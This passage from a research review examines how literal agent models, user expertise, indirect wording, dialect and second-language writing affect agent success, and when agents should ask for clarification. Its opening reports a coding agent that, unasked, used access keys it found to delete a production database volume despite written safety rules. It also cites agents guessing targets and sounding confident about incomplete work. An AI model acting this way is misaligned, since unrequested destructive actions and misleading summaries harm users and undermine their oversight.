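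Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that the company's token-creation process did not make the narrower options obvious. The command took effect at once, although the same deletion through Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours.

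Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and extended the 48-hour window to commands like the one the agent had sent.

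The accounts differ on the instruction's role. Ji and colleagues, who cite the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, present the case as underspecification, because the instruction did not confine the agent to the test environment. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He writes that the agent chose the deletion "entirely on its own initiative", although he had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Abdelwahab, whose company Crane was attacking, agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

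Neither Crane's post nor Abdelwahab's reply quotes the task as the agent received it. Crane later went through the session log in a recorded review. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, the log shows that the agent found the access keys on its own.

A clearer limit might not have saved the database. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If so, it could have made the same mistake even if it had been told to stay in the test environment, because it would have believed it was obeying. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with Crane's description of a routine task and a wrong assumption about the volume.

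One safety rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. The rule's wording therefore did not cover the deletion, although anyone who considered its purpose would have applied it. The task, however, called for a literal reading. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so an agent that kept strictly to the task would have reported the mismatch and stopped.

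Crane runs a software company, was paying for what he considered the best model available and had written down rules. His case shows that experience does not remove the risk, but it can't show that inexperienced users face more of it. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's customers used to be mostly engineers and now have a much wider range of experience than its designers expected. The less experienced ones may be less likely to notice that a token has more power than they need.

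### Guessing is a separate problem from literal reading

Much of the harm in UnderSpecBench came from agents guessing at a target, because the wording alone often did not identify one. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents picked a plausible candidate from the surroundings and went ahead. Training a model to read less literally would not fix this, and could make it worse if the model became more willing to fill gaps. Ji and colleagues recommend training models to ask when the target or scope is unclear and to act when both are fully specified, with a higher bar for irreversible actions.

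When constraints were missing in AM-Bench, the agents' failures were closer to literal reading. They used the tools that the request and tool descriptions offered, and broke a rule they had not seen. An agent that considered what the user would want kept private might have avoided some of these violations. Huang and colleagues advise users to state their constraints first, then the result they want, then the sources to use, but did not test whether this helps. The advice is also hardest to follow for the people who are least likely to know what their constraints are.

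Neither experiment compared a model tuned for literal reading with an otherwise similar one tuned to infer intent, so neither can show how much of the harm comes from tuning for literal reading. Both suggest that making a model less literal would not be enough unless it also got better at judging when to stop and ask.

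## Who succeeds and who notices failure in recorded use

Unlike experiments with planted gaps, records of real use show how people fare with instructions they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Novices succeeded much less often than other users. Chat records suggest that inexperienced users also let more of their failures pass without comment. In several workplace studies, by contrast, AI helped the least skilled workers most.

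### Expertise and success in Claude Code

A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each session. Researchers at Anthropic saw only totals across many users, not the individual transcripts.

The model rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating applies only to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a novice at that task. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce.

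The model also judged whether users had achieved their goals. A "verified success" also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out sessions with no clear goal, about 7.7% of the total. It then compared sessions that matched on the kind of work, estimated value, month, subject, and whether the user worked in software.

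| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

A session hit trouble if it contained clear signs of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it then failed without Claude writing any code.

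Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject helped nearly as much as mastery. Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

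Experts also got more work out of each message. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. This saves the expert time when the agent understands the prompt, but an agent that misreads it can go further in the wrong direction before anyone steps in.

### Rating skill and success from the same transcript

Some of the gap may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Suppose two people ask for the same script, and one adds, "run the tests before you finish". Her request raises her expertise rating, because the model rates expertise partly by what users ask Claude to verify. It also puts a passing test in the transcript, which can turn an ordinary success into a verified one. The other user's script may work equally well without a test in the transcript to show it.

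Novices were still about 14 points behind on the looser measure, at least partial success, which requires no such proof. The whole gap is therefore unlikely to come from who asks for tests. But the model judged success from the same transcript used to rate expertise, and a user may look more competent in a session that happens to go smoothly.

The success measure can also overstate how often novices succeed. If a florist looked at his tidied price lists and wrote "perfect, thanks" without noticing that the agent had deleted the wholesale lists, his session could still count as a verified success. If novices miss more errors than experts do, the real gap in success rates is wider than the recorded one.

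Anthropic reads its results as showing the value of domain knowledge. Its examples support this, but giving precise directions is also a large part of prompting skill. If the florist's bookkeeper left the wholesale lists out of her request, she could get a low rating for expertise in her own records. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap would close if novices learned to write better instructions without learning more about the subject.

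The figures for troubled sessions need particular care. Experts ran into trouble less often, and the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest expertise level to the highest. This suggests that experts tended to get stuck on harder problems, which should have made recovery less likely. But a novice who gets stuck on a routine problem may be in a session that was going badly from the start. Matching sessions by value only partly corrects for these differences.

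Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, the last month of the data, so most of the sessions used earlier, less literal models. Novices were already well behind with those models, so the study can't show that literal tuning caused the gap. It does provide a baseline. A wider gap in the same comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on similar tasks would be evidence for the hypothesis.

Success rates also leave out how much work users do to get a successful result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. (Anthropic took many of its illustrative examples from this collection.) A model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, yet users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who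 has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the output. Another type, the "vague requester", underspecifies the task and leaves decisions to the agent. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

An expert's success may therefore include a lot of time spent correcting the agent. Novices may spend less time on corrections and end up with more uncorrected errors.

### Who checks the work

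Developers who leave the coding to an agent seem to check its code less closely. In 41% of the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent wrote the code together. The agent may have done better work, or the developers may have checked less carefully. The security results support the second explanation, since code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves and about 3.2 times as many as jointly written code.

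But developers who leave the coding to an agent may still be skilled. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compares developers by experience more directly, using 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. Experienced core developers reviewed the changes more deeply and suggested alternative solutions. Less experienced peripheral developers tended to accept changes even when the checks were incomplete. The study excludes rejected changes, so it doesn't show how often either group caught an error and rejected the work.

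### Failures that nobody mentions

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. They found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

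In one common type of invisible failure, the "silent mismatch", the AI misreads the user's goal but gives such a plausible answer that neither side mentions the error. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed. Someone who walks away may know the answer was useless, so invisible failures don't always go unnoticed. Unnoticed failures can do more harm, because a user who believes a wrong answer may act on it, while one who gives up has lost a few minutes.

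In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026), Potts and Sudhof examined whether this varies with skill. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted users into four levels of fluency, meaning skill in using AI, based on behaviour such as refining a request over several messages or passively accepting the reply. Other models looked for failures. The main results cover 20,969 conversations and exclude two large, unusual batches. One was built on a viral recipe for writing image prompts, and the other apparently came from a chatbot in a gaming group.

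The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and the least fluent in only 24%. But 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% of the most fluent users'. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives the share of all conversations that contained an invisible failure:

- least fluent: 0.24 × 0.856 = 0.205, or about 21%
- most fluent: 0.64 × 0.221 = 0.141, or about 14%

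So the least fluent users had far fewer failures overall but more invisible ones. But that ordering depends on how failures are categorized. Potts and Sudhof also label some failures "mixed", and these make up about 19% of the most fluent users' failures but only about 2% of the least fluent users'.

| Share of all conversations | Least fluent | Most fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible failure | 21% | 14% |
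| Mixed failure | under 1% | 12% |
| Visible failure | 3% | 38% |

If mixed failures count as invisible, invisible failures total about 21% for the least fluent users and 26% for the most fluent, which reverses the order. The difference in visible failures is much larger and does not depend on how mixed failures are counted.

The most fluent users also brought more complex tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the least fluent, which helps to explain why they had more failures. Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model that controlled for complexity, number of turns and subject. In that model, each step up the fluency scale raised the odds of success by about 12% and roughly doubled the odds that a failure would be visible.

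The second result follows partly from the definitions, because pushing back against a bad answer makes a user look fluent and also makes the failure visible. Somebody who sends one message and leaves has no chance to push back. When the earlier study looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%. Still, the contrast is large enough that it is reasonable to assume unequal detection, as in the invented figures for experts and novices.

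The chats are also old. They used models ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, whose mistakes few current users would recognise. To see whether the pattern would last, Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures became much less common, but the vast majority of those that remained were invisible. The high share of invisible failures was almost inevitable, because each test consisted of one old request and one new reply, so no user could object.

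Failures could be easier or harder to notice with agents than with chatbots. When a programming agent fails, it often produces an error message or a failed test, which even a novice can see. When an agent that tidies files fails, the user may see only a positive summary and a shorter list of files, which makes the failure harder to notice.

### Studies in which AI narrowed the gap

In two workplace studies, AI helped less skilled workers more than skilled ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). According to a summary by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with gains of roughly 30–34% for novice or less skilled workers and little change for the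 most experienced. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who had started in the lower half improved their performance by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

When a customer described a problem, the software suggested a reply, which the support worker read and could then send, change or ignore. The worker did not have to instruct the software. Workers who could recognise a good reply but not compose one gained a lot. A person using an agent has to compose the request and may see the result only after the agent has acted, so they need some of the skills that the support software supplied.

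This explanation doesn't work as well for the consultants, who wrote their own prompts. But the consultants, unlike the florist, had a written task from the experimenters, so they could pass on most of what the model needed without working out what to say.

### Testing the explanation in 2026

Programming allows a direct comparison between autocomplete, which suggests code as developers type, and agents, which developers have to instruct. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied both in the programming software Cursor. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, less experienced workers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, but with agents the pattern reversed. An extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code, even after Sarkar allowed for role, sector and seniority. LeadDev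 quotes his suggestion that work may be shifting from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents".

This matches the explanation's prediction, although accepted code is not always good. Experienced developers may write better instructions, choose more suitable tasks or trust the agent more readily.

A larger study found no such reversal. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier, and counted commits, which are saved sets of code changes. For agents that work without supervision, it counted the commits the agents themselves wrote.

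| Increase in commits after 21–30 weeks | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 85% | 21% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 217% | 62% |
| Agents working without supervision | 105% | 7% |

The least active developers gained the most from every tool in percentage terms. If having to write instructions cancelled the advantage AI gives weaker users, the agents should have shown a different pattern from autocomplete.

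These percentages have very different starting points, though. With agents working alongside them, the least active developers went from about 0.4 commits a week to 1.3, while the most active went from about 21 to 34. A developer who seldom commits code may also be a busy expert rather than a novice. More commits also does not necessarily mean more useful software: agents working alongside developers raised the number of commits by 109% but the number of finished releases by only about 20%. The study is therefore good evidence that agents did not shut out less active developers, but weaker evidence about how many misreadings those developers had to deal with.

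Cruces and colleagues gave the same business problem to 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Participants read an email from a manager, studied several sources of information, and replied with a diagnosis and a solution. Roughly half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The more educated group outperformed the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant. The assistant reduced that gap to 0.139, closing about three-quarters of it.

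These participants had to write their own prompts, and the more educated wrote somewhat better ones, with more detailed guidance on how to think about the problem. They were also 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request. The less educated still gained more, so even a model as literal as GPT-4.1 can narrow a skill gap on some tasks. A less literal model might have narrowed it further, but the experiment didn't include one.

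It probably helped that the materials contained everything the assistant needed and that, as in the image-generation experiment, nobody had to find out what someone outside the exchange needed.

In a follow-up without the assistant, Cruces and colleagues asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the task. Among those who had relied heavily on the assistant, people who spent little time on the task had submitted equally good answers but scored about 0.67 standard deviations lower on the follow-up than people who spent longer. Someone who can't explain the problem will have trouble spotting a wrong solution. Relying heavily on the assistant and spending little time was about as common among the more educated (24%) as among the less educated (21%), so in this study the risk was not confined to people with weaker skills.

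Results are less equal when the model isn't given the whole task. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment by Otis and colleagues in which entrepreneurs in Kenya received an AI business assistant. Revenue and profits did not change significantly on average, but the stronger performers gained and the weaker ones lost. The entrepreneurs presumably had to describe their own businesses and choose which advice to follow, and no briefing could have done that for them.

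Two experiments with negotiating agents come closest to separating the effect of delegating from that of writing instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bought or sold on their behalf. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended on who had written the instructions, although the agents had no information about that person. The paper calls skill at this kind of prompting "machine fluency" and finds that people differ significantly in it.

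Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) removed the need for instructions in *Choose Your Agent*. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the software already knew what each chip was worth to each player. The same model served as an adviser that recommended moves, a coach that commented on the player's plan, or a delegate that moved on the player's behalf. Groups with the delegate made the largest average gains, though the improvement over groups without AI was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players preferred the adviser to the delegate by 44% to 19%, many because they wanted to stay in control.

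Handing over the decision did no apparent harm when the agent already had the player's goal. The games differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, and Zhu and colleagues did not sort players by their skill at writing instructions because players did not have to write any. A direct test would use one game with two versions of the agent, one that starts with the player's values and one that has to learn them from what the player writes.

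## Users writing in a second language, in dialect or in haste

Whether an agent reads literally or infers intent matters mainly when an instruction, however well spelled, omits something the task depends on or states something the writer didn't mean. It matters less when only the spelling, grammar or idiom is odd. A misspelled word usually has one plausible correction, so both kinds of agent will find the "retial" lists.

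People who write in a second language, in dialect or in haste can produce both kinds of problem:

| | Unusual form | Missing or misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Second language | "Delete list of last year" | "Keep the actual lists", by a Portuguese speaker who means the current ones (*atual*) |
| Dialect | "The old lists need deleted", as some Scots would put it | "Send it just now", which to many South Africans means "in a while" |
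| Haste | "dlete teh old retial lists" | No word about the wholesale lists |

Someone writing in a second language may write "keep the actual lists" to mean the current ones. A spellchecker would accept the phrase, and nothing in it shows the intended meaning. Second-language writers may also leave out an exception because they can't easily phrase it. Dialect speakers are fluent, so they have less reason to leave things out, but they may use a familiar word in a local sense. The florist typed accurately even though he was in a hurry.

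### When a question is an order

Indirect requests involve both form and content, because politeness changes the literal meaning of the request. In its guide to current Claude models, Anthropic notes that if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes offer suggestions when the user wanted it to make the edits. Anthropic advises writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead.

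The example is indirect in two ways. "Can you" is literally a question about ability, but Claude readily understands it as a request. "Suggest" is harder to interpret, because some people use it to soften an order and others want suggestions. Suggesting is probably the safer mistake, since the user sees at once that nothing has changed and can ask again. But people who habitually soften their requests will have to ask again more often.

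OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and it offers developers a prompt to make the model act more readily. The prompt tells the model to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work when they indicate a request for action, and not to stop at "Yes" or at a plan. With that prompt, a user who wanted only suggestions might find that the model had already made edits.

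Politeness conventions also differ between languages. In the 1980s, the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka and colleagues compared how speakers of several languages word requests, which they classed as direct ("delete the lists"), conventionally indirect ("could you delete the lists?") or hints ("that folder is getting full"). Speakers of Argentinian Spanish, for example, were more direct than speakers of Australian English. People often carry such habits into a second language, where a listener may find them blunt or evasive. Bluntness helps with an agent that takes instructions literally. A second-language writer who uses bare imperatives could therefore do better than a native speaker who writes "I was wondering whether you might be able to", but a second-language writer who is used to hinting could do worse.

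### What polite wording did to email agents

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents. It tested email assistants on the same tasks in different wordings. A language model rewrote each request in several styles, and a rule-based program turned it into four varieties of English. Another model checked that every version still asked for the same thing. The tests were 400 questions about an email archive, 50 conversations in which the assistant had to use tools, and 90 office email tasks. The table shows the changes in success rate, in percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

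| Wording | Questions | Conversations with tools | Email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Stressed or urgent | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| As short as possible | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Learner-like grammar | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
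| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

(These significance tests make no allowance for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the 30 changes could have earned an asterisk by chance.)

Indirect wording was the only style that lowered success on all three tests. It also obscured the request the most, since only 5–13% of the indirect versions kept the original action verb as the main verb. Formal versions usually kept the verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could delete".

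When the wording was indirect or formal, the agents mostly did too little. In the conversations, the share of required tool calls they made fell by about 11 percentage points with indirect wording and 10 points with formal wording, with no significant change in wrong actions. In the email tasks, formal wording raised the share of runs in which the agent did nothing from 0.4% to 12.2% and lowered the share with an unwanted change from 8.9% to 4.8%. The florist would be better off with an agent that did too little to the wholesale lists. But a user who asked for three emails and got two can easily miss the omission, because the agent's reply can still sound confident.

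Some of the loss may come from how the requests were rewritten. The instructions for the formal versions listed openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check", which suit a question better than an order. An agent that responded by asking for a go-ahead would have failed, because the email test scored only the final state of the mailbox and other records. Among the indirect email requests, only 64 of 90 passed the checks, largely because requests that hid the operation often lost the name of the record too. But the detailed results list all 90. If they include the rejected requests, lost content caused part of that 10.7-point drop.

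An agent that treats "that folder is getting full" as a remark is reading literally, so these results fit the hypothesis better than most. But neither Chen and colleagues nor the studies of second-language, dialect or hurried writing that follow compared a more and a less literal version of the same model, so none of them can show that literal tuning caused a loss. The differences between models don't clearly point to literal tuning either. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as better at inferring a user's goal, yet GPT-5.6 Terra lost about 43% of its successful conversations when the wording was indirect. The older GPT-5.4-mini lost about 53%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lost about 36%.

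### Second-language English

Early research found that models could perform worse for people merely because they appeared to be second-language speakers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and the Claude Opus of the time on multiple-choice questions, adding a short biography of the user before each question without changing the question. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

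The question's form and content had not changed, so the models were reacting to who seemed to be asking. Few people describe themselves this way to an agent, but it may infer the same things from their grammar. *Native Design Bias* (2024) compared prompts by native and non-native writers. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet first had to guess whether the writer was a native speaker, they did significantly better on the native writers' prompts, whether or not the guess was right. When told to respond as if to a non-native speaker, Sonnet answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. A more literal model would have answered in English. Models that infer intent are supposed to help these users, but they can hurt them by also making inferences about who they are.

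The largest experiment on newer models is by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*. They took real Chinese requests for help with writing and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models that anyone can download, and another model graded the responses out of five.

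Responses were 0.04–0.14 points better for each step up in a dimension of fluency. If the steps add up evenly, responses at the best level of one dimension would be 0.12–0.42 points better than those at the worst. Responses from a model ten times larger were about 0.21 points better. A second-language writer with poor spelling may therefore get responses of the quality expected from a considerably smaller model, though the difference is less than half a point.

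The experiment only partly separates form from content. Content and mechanics, which includes spelling and punctuation, had the largest effects. The models rarely copied users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but poorly organised prompts tended to produce poorly organised responses. "Content" covers relevance and the development of ideas, so a low score could reflect lost information. People who checked 100 translations rated how well they preserved the meaning at 4.13 out of 5 on average. The grading model was also given a good translation of the original request, so a response that faithfully followed a misleading translation could lose marks for missing what the user wanted, which is the kind of error that literal reading produces.

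Zhou and colleagues tested only the first response. A user can correct a poor draft, but that takes time, and presumably more time in a second language.

In the email experiment, where the meaning was meant to stay fixed, learner-like grammar lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's success significantly only in the conversations with tools. Formal English lowered it more, both in those conversations and in the email tasks. Many people learn formal English at school, and a second-language writer who asks a chatbot to make an instruction "more professional" before sending it to an agent may be reducing the chance that the agent succeeds.

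### Dialect

Some dialect gaps have closed when models reason before they answer. In *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o-mini answered 33–36% of maths problems correctly in five dialects, including Jamaican and Indian English, and 89% in standard American English. When it worked through the problems step by step, it reached 89–92% in dialect, closing the gap. On a set of logic problems, however, it scored about 60% in dialect and 73% in standard English, with or without the steps. Most leading models now reason before answering, so they probably no longer have the maths gap, but the logic result suggests that this may not hold for every task.

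Another comparison, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), found smaller losses in a more capable model. On a broad test of knowledge, the small model Gemma 2B lost 18.5 points when the questions were in Indian English, while GPT-4o-mini lost 9.1. These figures probably overstate the harm because they cover only questions that each model had first answered correctly in standard English. Scores could therefore only fall, and any random change of answer counted as a loss.

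Greater capability didn't bring greater robustness to dialect in the email experiment. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best results with the original wording, but dialect significantly lowered its scores in six of eight comparisons. For Kimi K2.6, dialect made no significant difference in any of the eight. When the assistants answered questions, most of the harm from dialect came after they had found the right email. These results are a worst case, because the program that produced the dialects applied every documented feature it could, while real speakers mix dialect and standard forms much more freely.

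Agent tests rarely cover writing in a second language, in dialect or in haste. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) derives its user errors from logs of real use, but they are errors of content, such as ambiguous or contradictory instructions. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) tests agents on seven kinds of difficult user behaviour, but only in English, and it leaves out differences in language between cultures.

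### Typing errors, informality and very short requests

Surface errors in a patient's message can change the medical advice a model gives, at least with older models. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typing errors or extra spaces, removed capital letters, or made the tone more uncertain or more dramatic. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a specialist medical model then gave advice in response to the messages.

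Because models' answers vary from run to run, Gourabathina and colleagues compared the results with reruns of the original message. Models wrongly told patients to look after themselves at home more often when messages contained typing errors (by 1.8 percentage points), lowercase text (4.6 points) or dramatic language (5.9 points). In simulated conversations based on medical exam cases, typing errors cut diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points.

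Because the clinical facts stayed the same, these are effects of form, but they may have little to do with errors. Swapping the patient's gender where it had no medical relevance lowered diagnostic accuracy slightly more than typing errors did, and those messages contained no misspellings. The paper attributes the results to general brittleness in the models. Anyone whose message differed from the original in some trivial way was at risk, including hurried patients.

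Newer models seem to handle informality better. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 60 low-risk health questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, varying the wording to make 4,320 prompts. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much important information it left out. Colloquial wording made almost no difference (0.003 points), but wording typical of people with little medical knowledge raised the omission score by 0.12 points. The answers were still accurate, with no factual errors in the 230 that medically trained reviewers checked, but they contained fewer explanations and next steps.

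That second effect arose partly because the more knowledgeable versions used medical terms and gave the model clearer context. This is closer to the bookkeeper's advantage over the florist's nephew than to the effect of bad spelling. Xu and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told models to keep the medical content the same however the user wrote. It reduced omissions by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen, but slightly increased them for DeepSeek.

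Agents also handled casual writing well. Casual wording, which in the email requests meant no capitals, loose punctuation and shorthand such as "pls" and "lmk", caused GPT-5.6 Terra no significant loss on any test. Stressed or urgent wording significantly reduced success only in the email tasks. Very short wording reduced success in the conversations with tools, where the requests were already terse, but did no significant harm elsewhere.

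All of these versions were supposed to keep every name, date and detail, which people in a hurry seldom manage to do. The florist's message is risky because the florist didn't mention the wholesale lists. Omissions of this kind led to the worst results in the tests by Huang and colleagues. For hurried users of current agents, missing information probably matters far more than writing style.

### Writing in one's own language

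A second-language writer can often avoid English, and for question answering this may now make the answers only slightly worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. The largest difference was 2.5 percentage points, in favour of English, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the health study, Chinese questions received slightly more complete answers than English ones. However, exam and health questions are clearly stated, so they test whether a model understands the language more than whether it can work out what somebody left unsaid.

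Agents still behave differently outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.6 on matching tasks in English and other languages. In the other languages, all three used more of their tool calls to explore and fewer to make changes, and their most common failure was carrying out the wrong number of actions. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as more literal than its predecessors, but the other two models shifted in the same direction, so literal tuning is unlikely to be the main cause.

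The shop owner who writes six words in English could explain the whole job in Portuguese, including which lists to keep and why. With that explanation, the agent might still do too little or too much, but it would know about the wholesale lists.

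## When an agent should ask, and whom the questions help

A clarifying question might take two minutes of the user's time and save an hour, or save nothing. How much it saves depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong, how bad a wrong guess would be, and whether the user can answer the question.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent would guess wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess, *a* the chance that the user can answer correctly, and *k* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

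*p* × *C* × *a* > *k*

The left side is the average loss that a question prevents. Suppose a question takes the user 2 minutes to read and answer. This figure and the others are invented.

| User | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Chance the user can answer | Average saving | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 20 minutes | 95% | 0.95 minutes | No |
| Novice who can often answer | 40% | 60 minutes | 60% | 14.4 minutes | Yes |
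| Novice who rarely can | 40% | 60 minutes | 5% | 1.2 minutes | No |

The question would take more of the expert's time than it saves. But if the expert lost 60 minutes to a wrong guess, the question would save 2.85 minutes on average, so an agent about to delete files might reasonably ask the hardware dealer as well as the florist.

The novice in the last row is just as likely to suffer a serious mistake as the one above, but a question barely helps. The florist is in this position if the agent asks him which lists to keep. The agent would do better to show him options or a draft, such as the files it proposes to delete, with the wholesale lists in a separate group. People can often spot a mistake in front of them that they couldn't have described beforehand. If the florist had an even chance of spotting this mistake in the draft, spending two minutes looking at it would save 12 minutes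 on average.

The rule simplifies by treating a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, but a florist who confidently replies "delete those too" may stop worrying about lists he should have checked. It also counts 2 minutes per question for everyone, though a question in English may take a Portuguese speaker twice as long.

Designers have used this kind of reasoning for decades. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the costs, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When it couldn't identify a specific day and time, it showed the relevant week instead of making a poor guess, which Horvitz called "doing less" but doing it correctly.

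*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of the rule to language models. The agent lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and works out how good its best action would be if it acted now. It then works out how good its best action would be after each possible answer to a question. The average improvement is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value outweighs the burden of asking. The three-part product above is the special case in which an answer either settles the matter or reveals nothing.

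This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Dong and colleagues made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the agent had a reason to ask more questions when the stakes were higher.

Sometimes it takes less effort to act and let the user correct the result than to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches and found that asking first often added nothing when corrections took little effort. But the simulated user knew the true intent and judged each answer against it. Real users can correct only what they notice, and in the chat records that Potts and Sudhof studied, the least fluent users let most failures pass without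 comment. An agent could therefore be right to act first for an expert and ask first for a novice, even when both make the same request.

### Why models seldom ask

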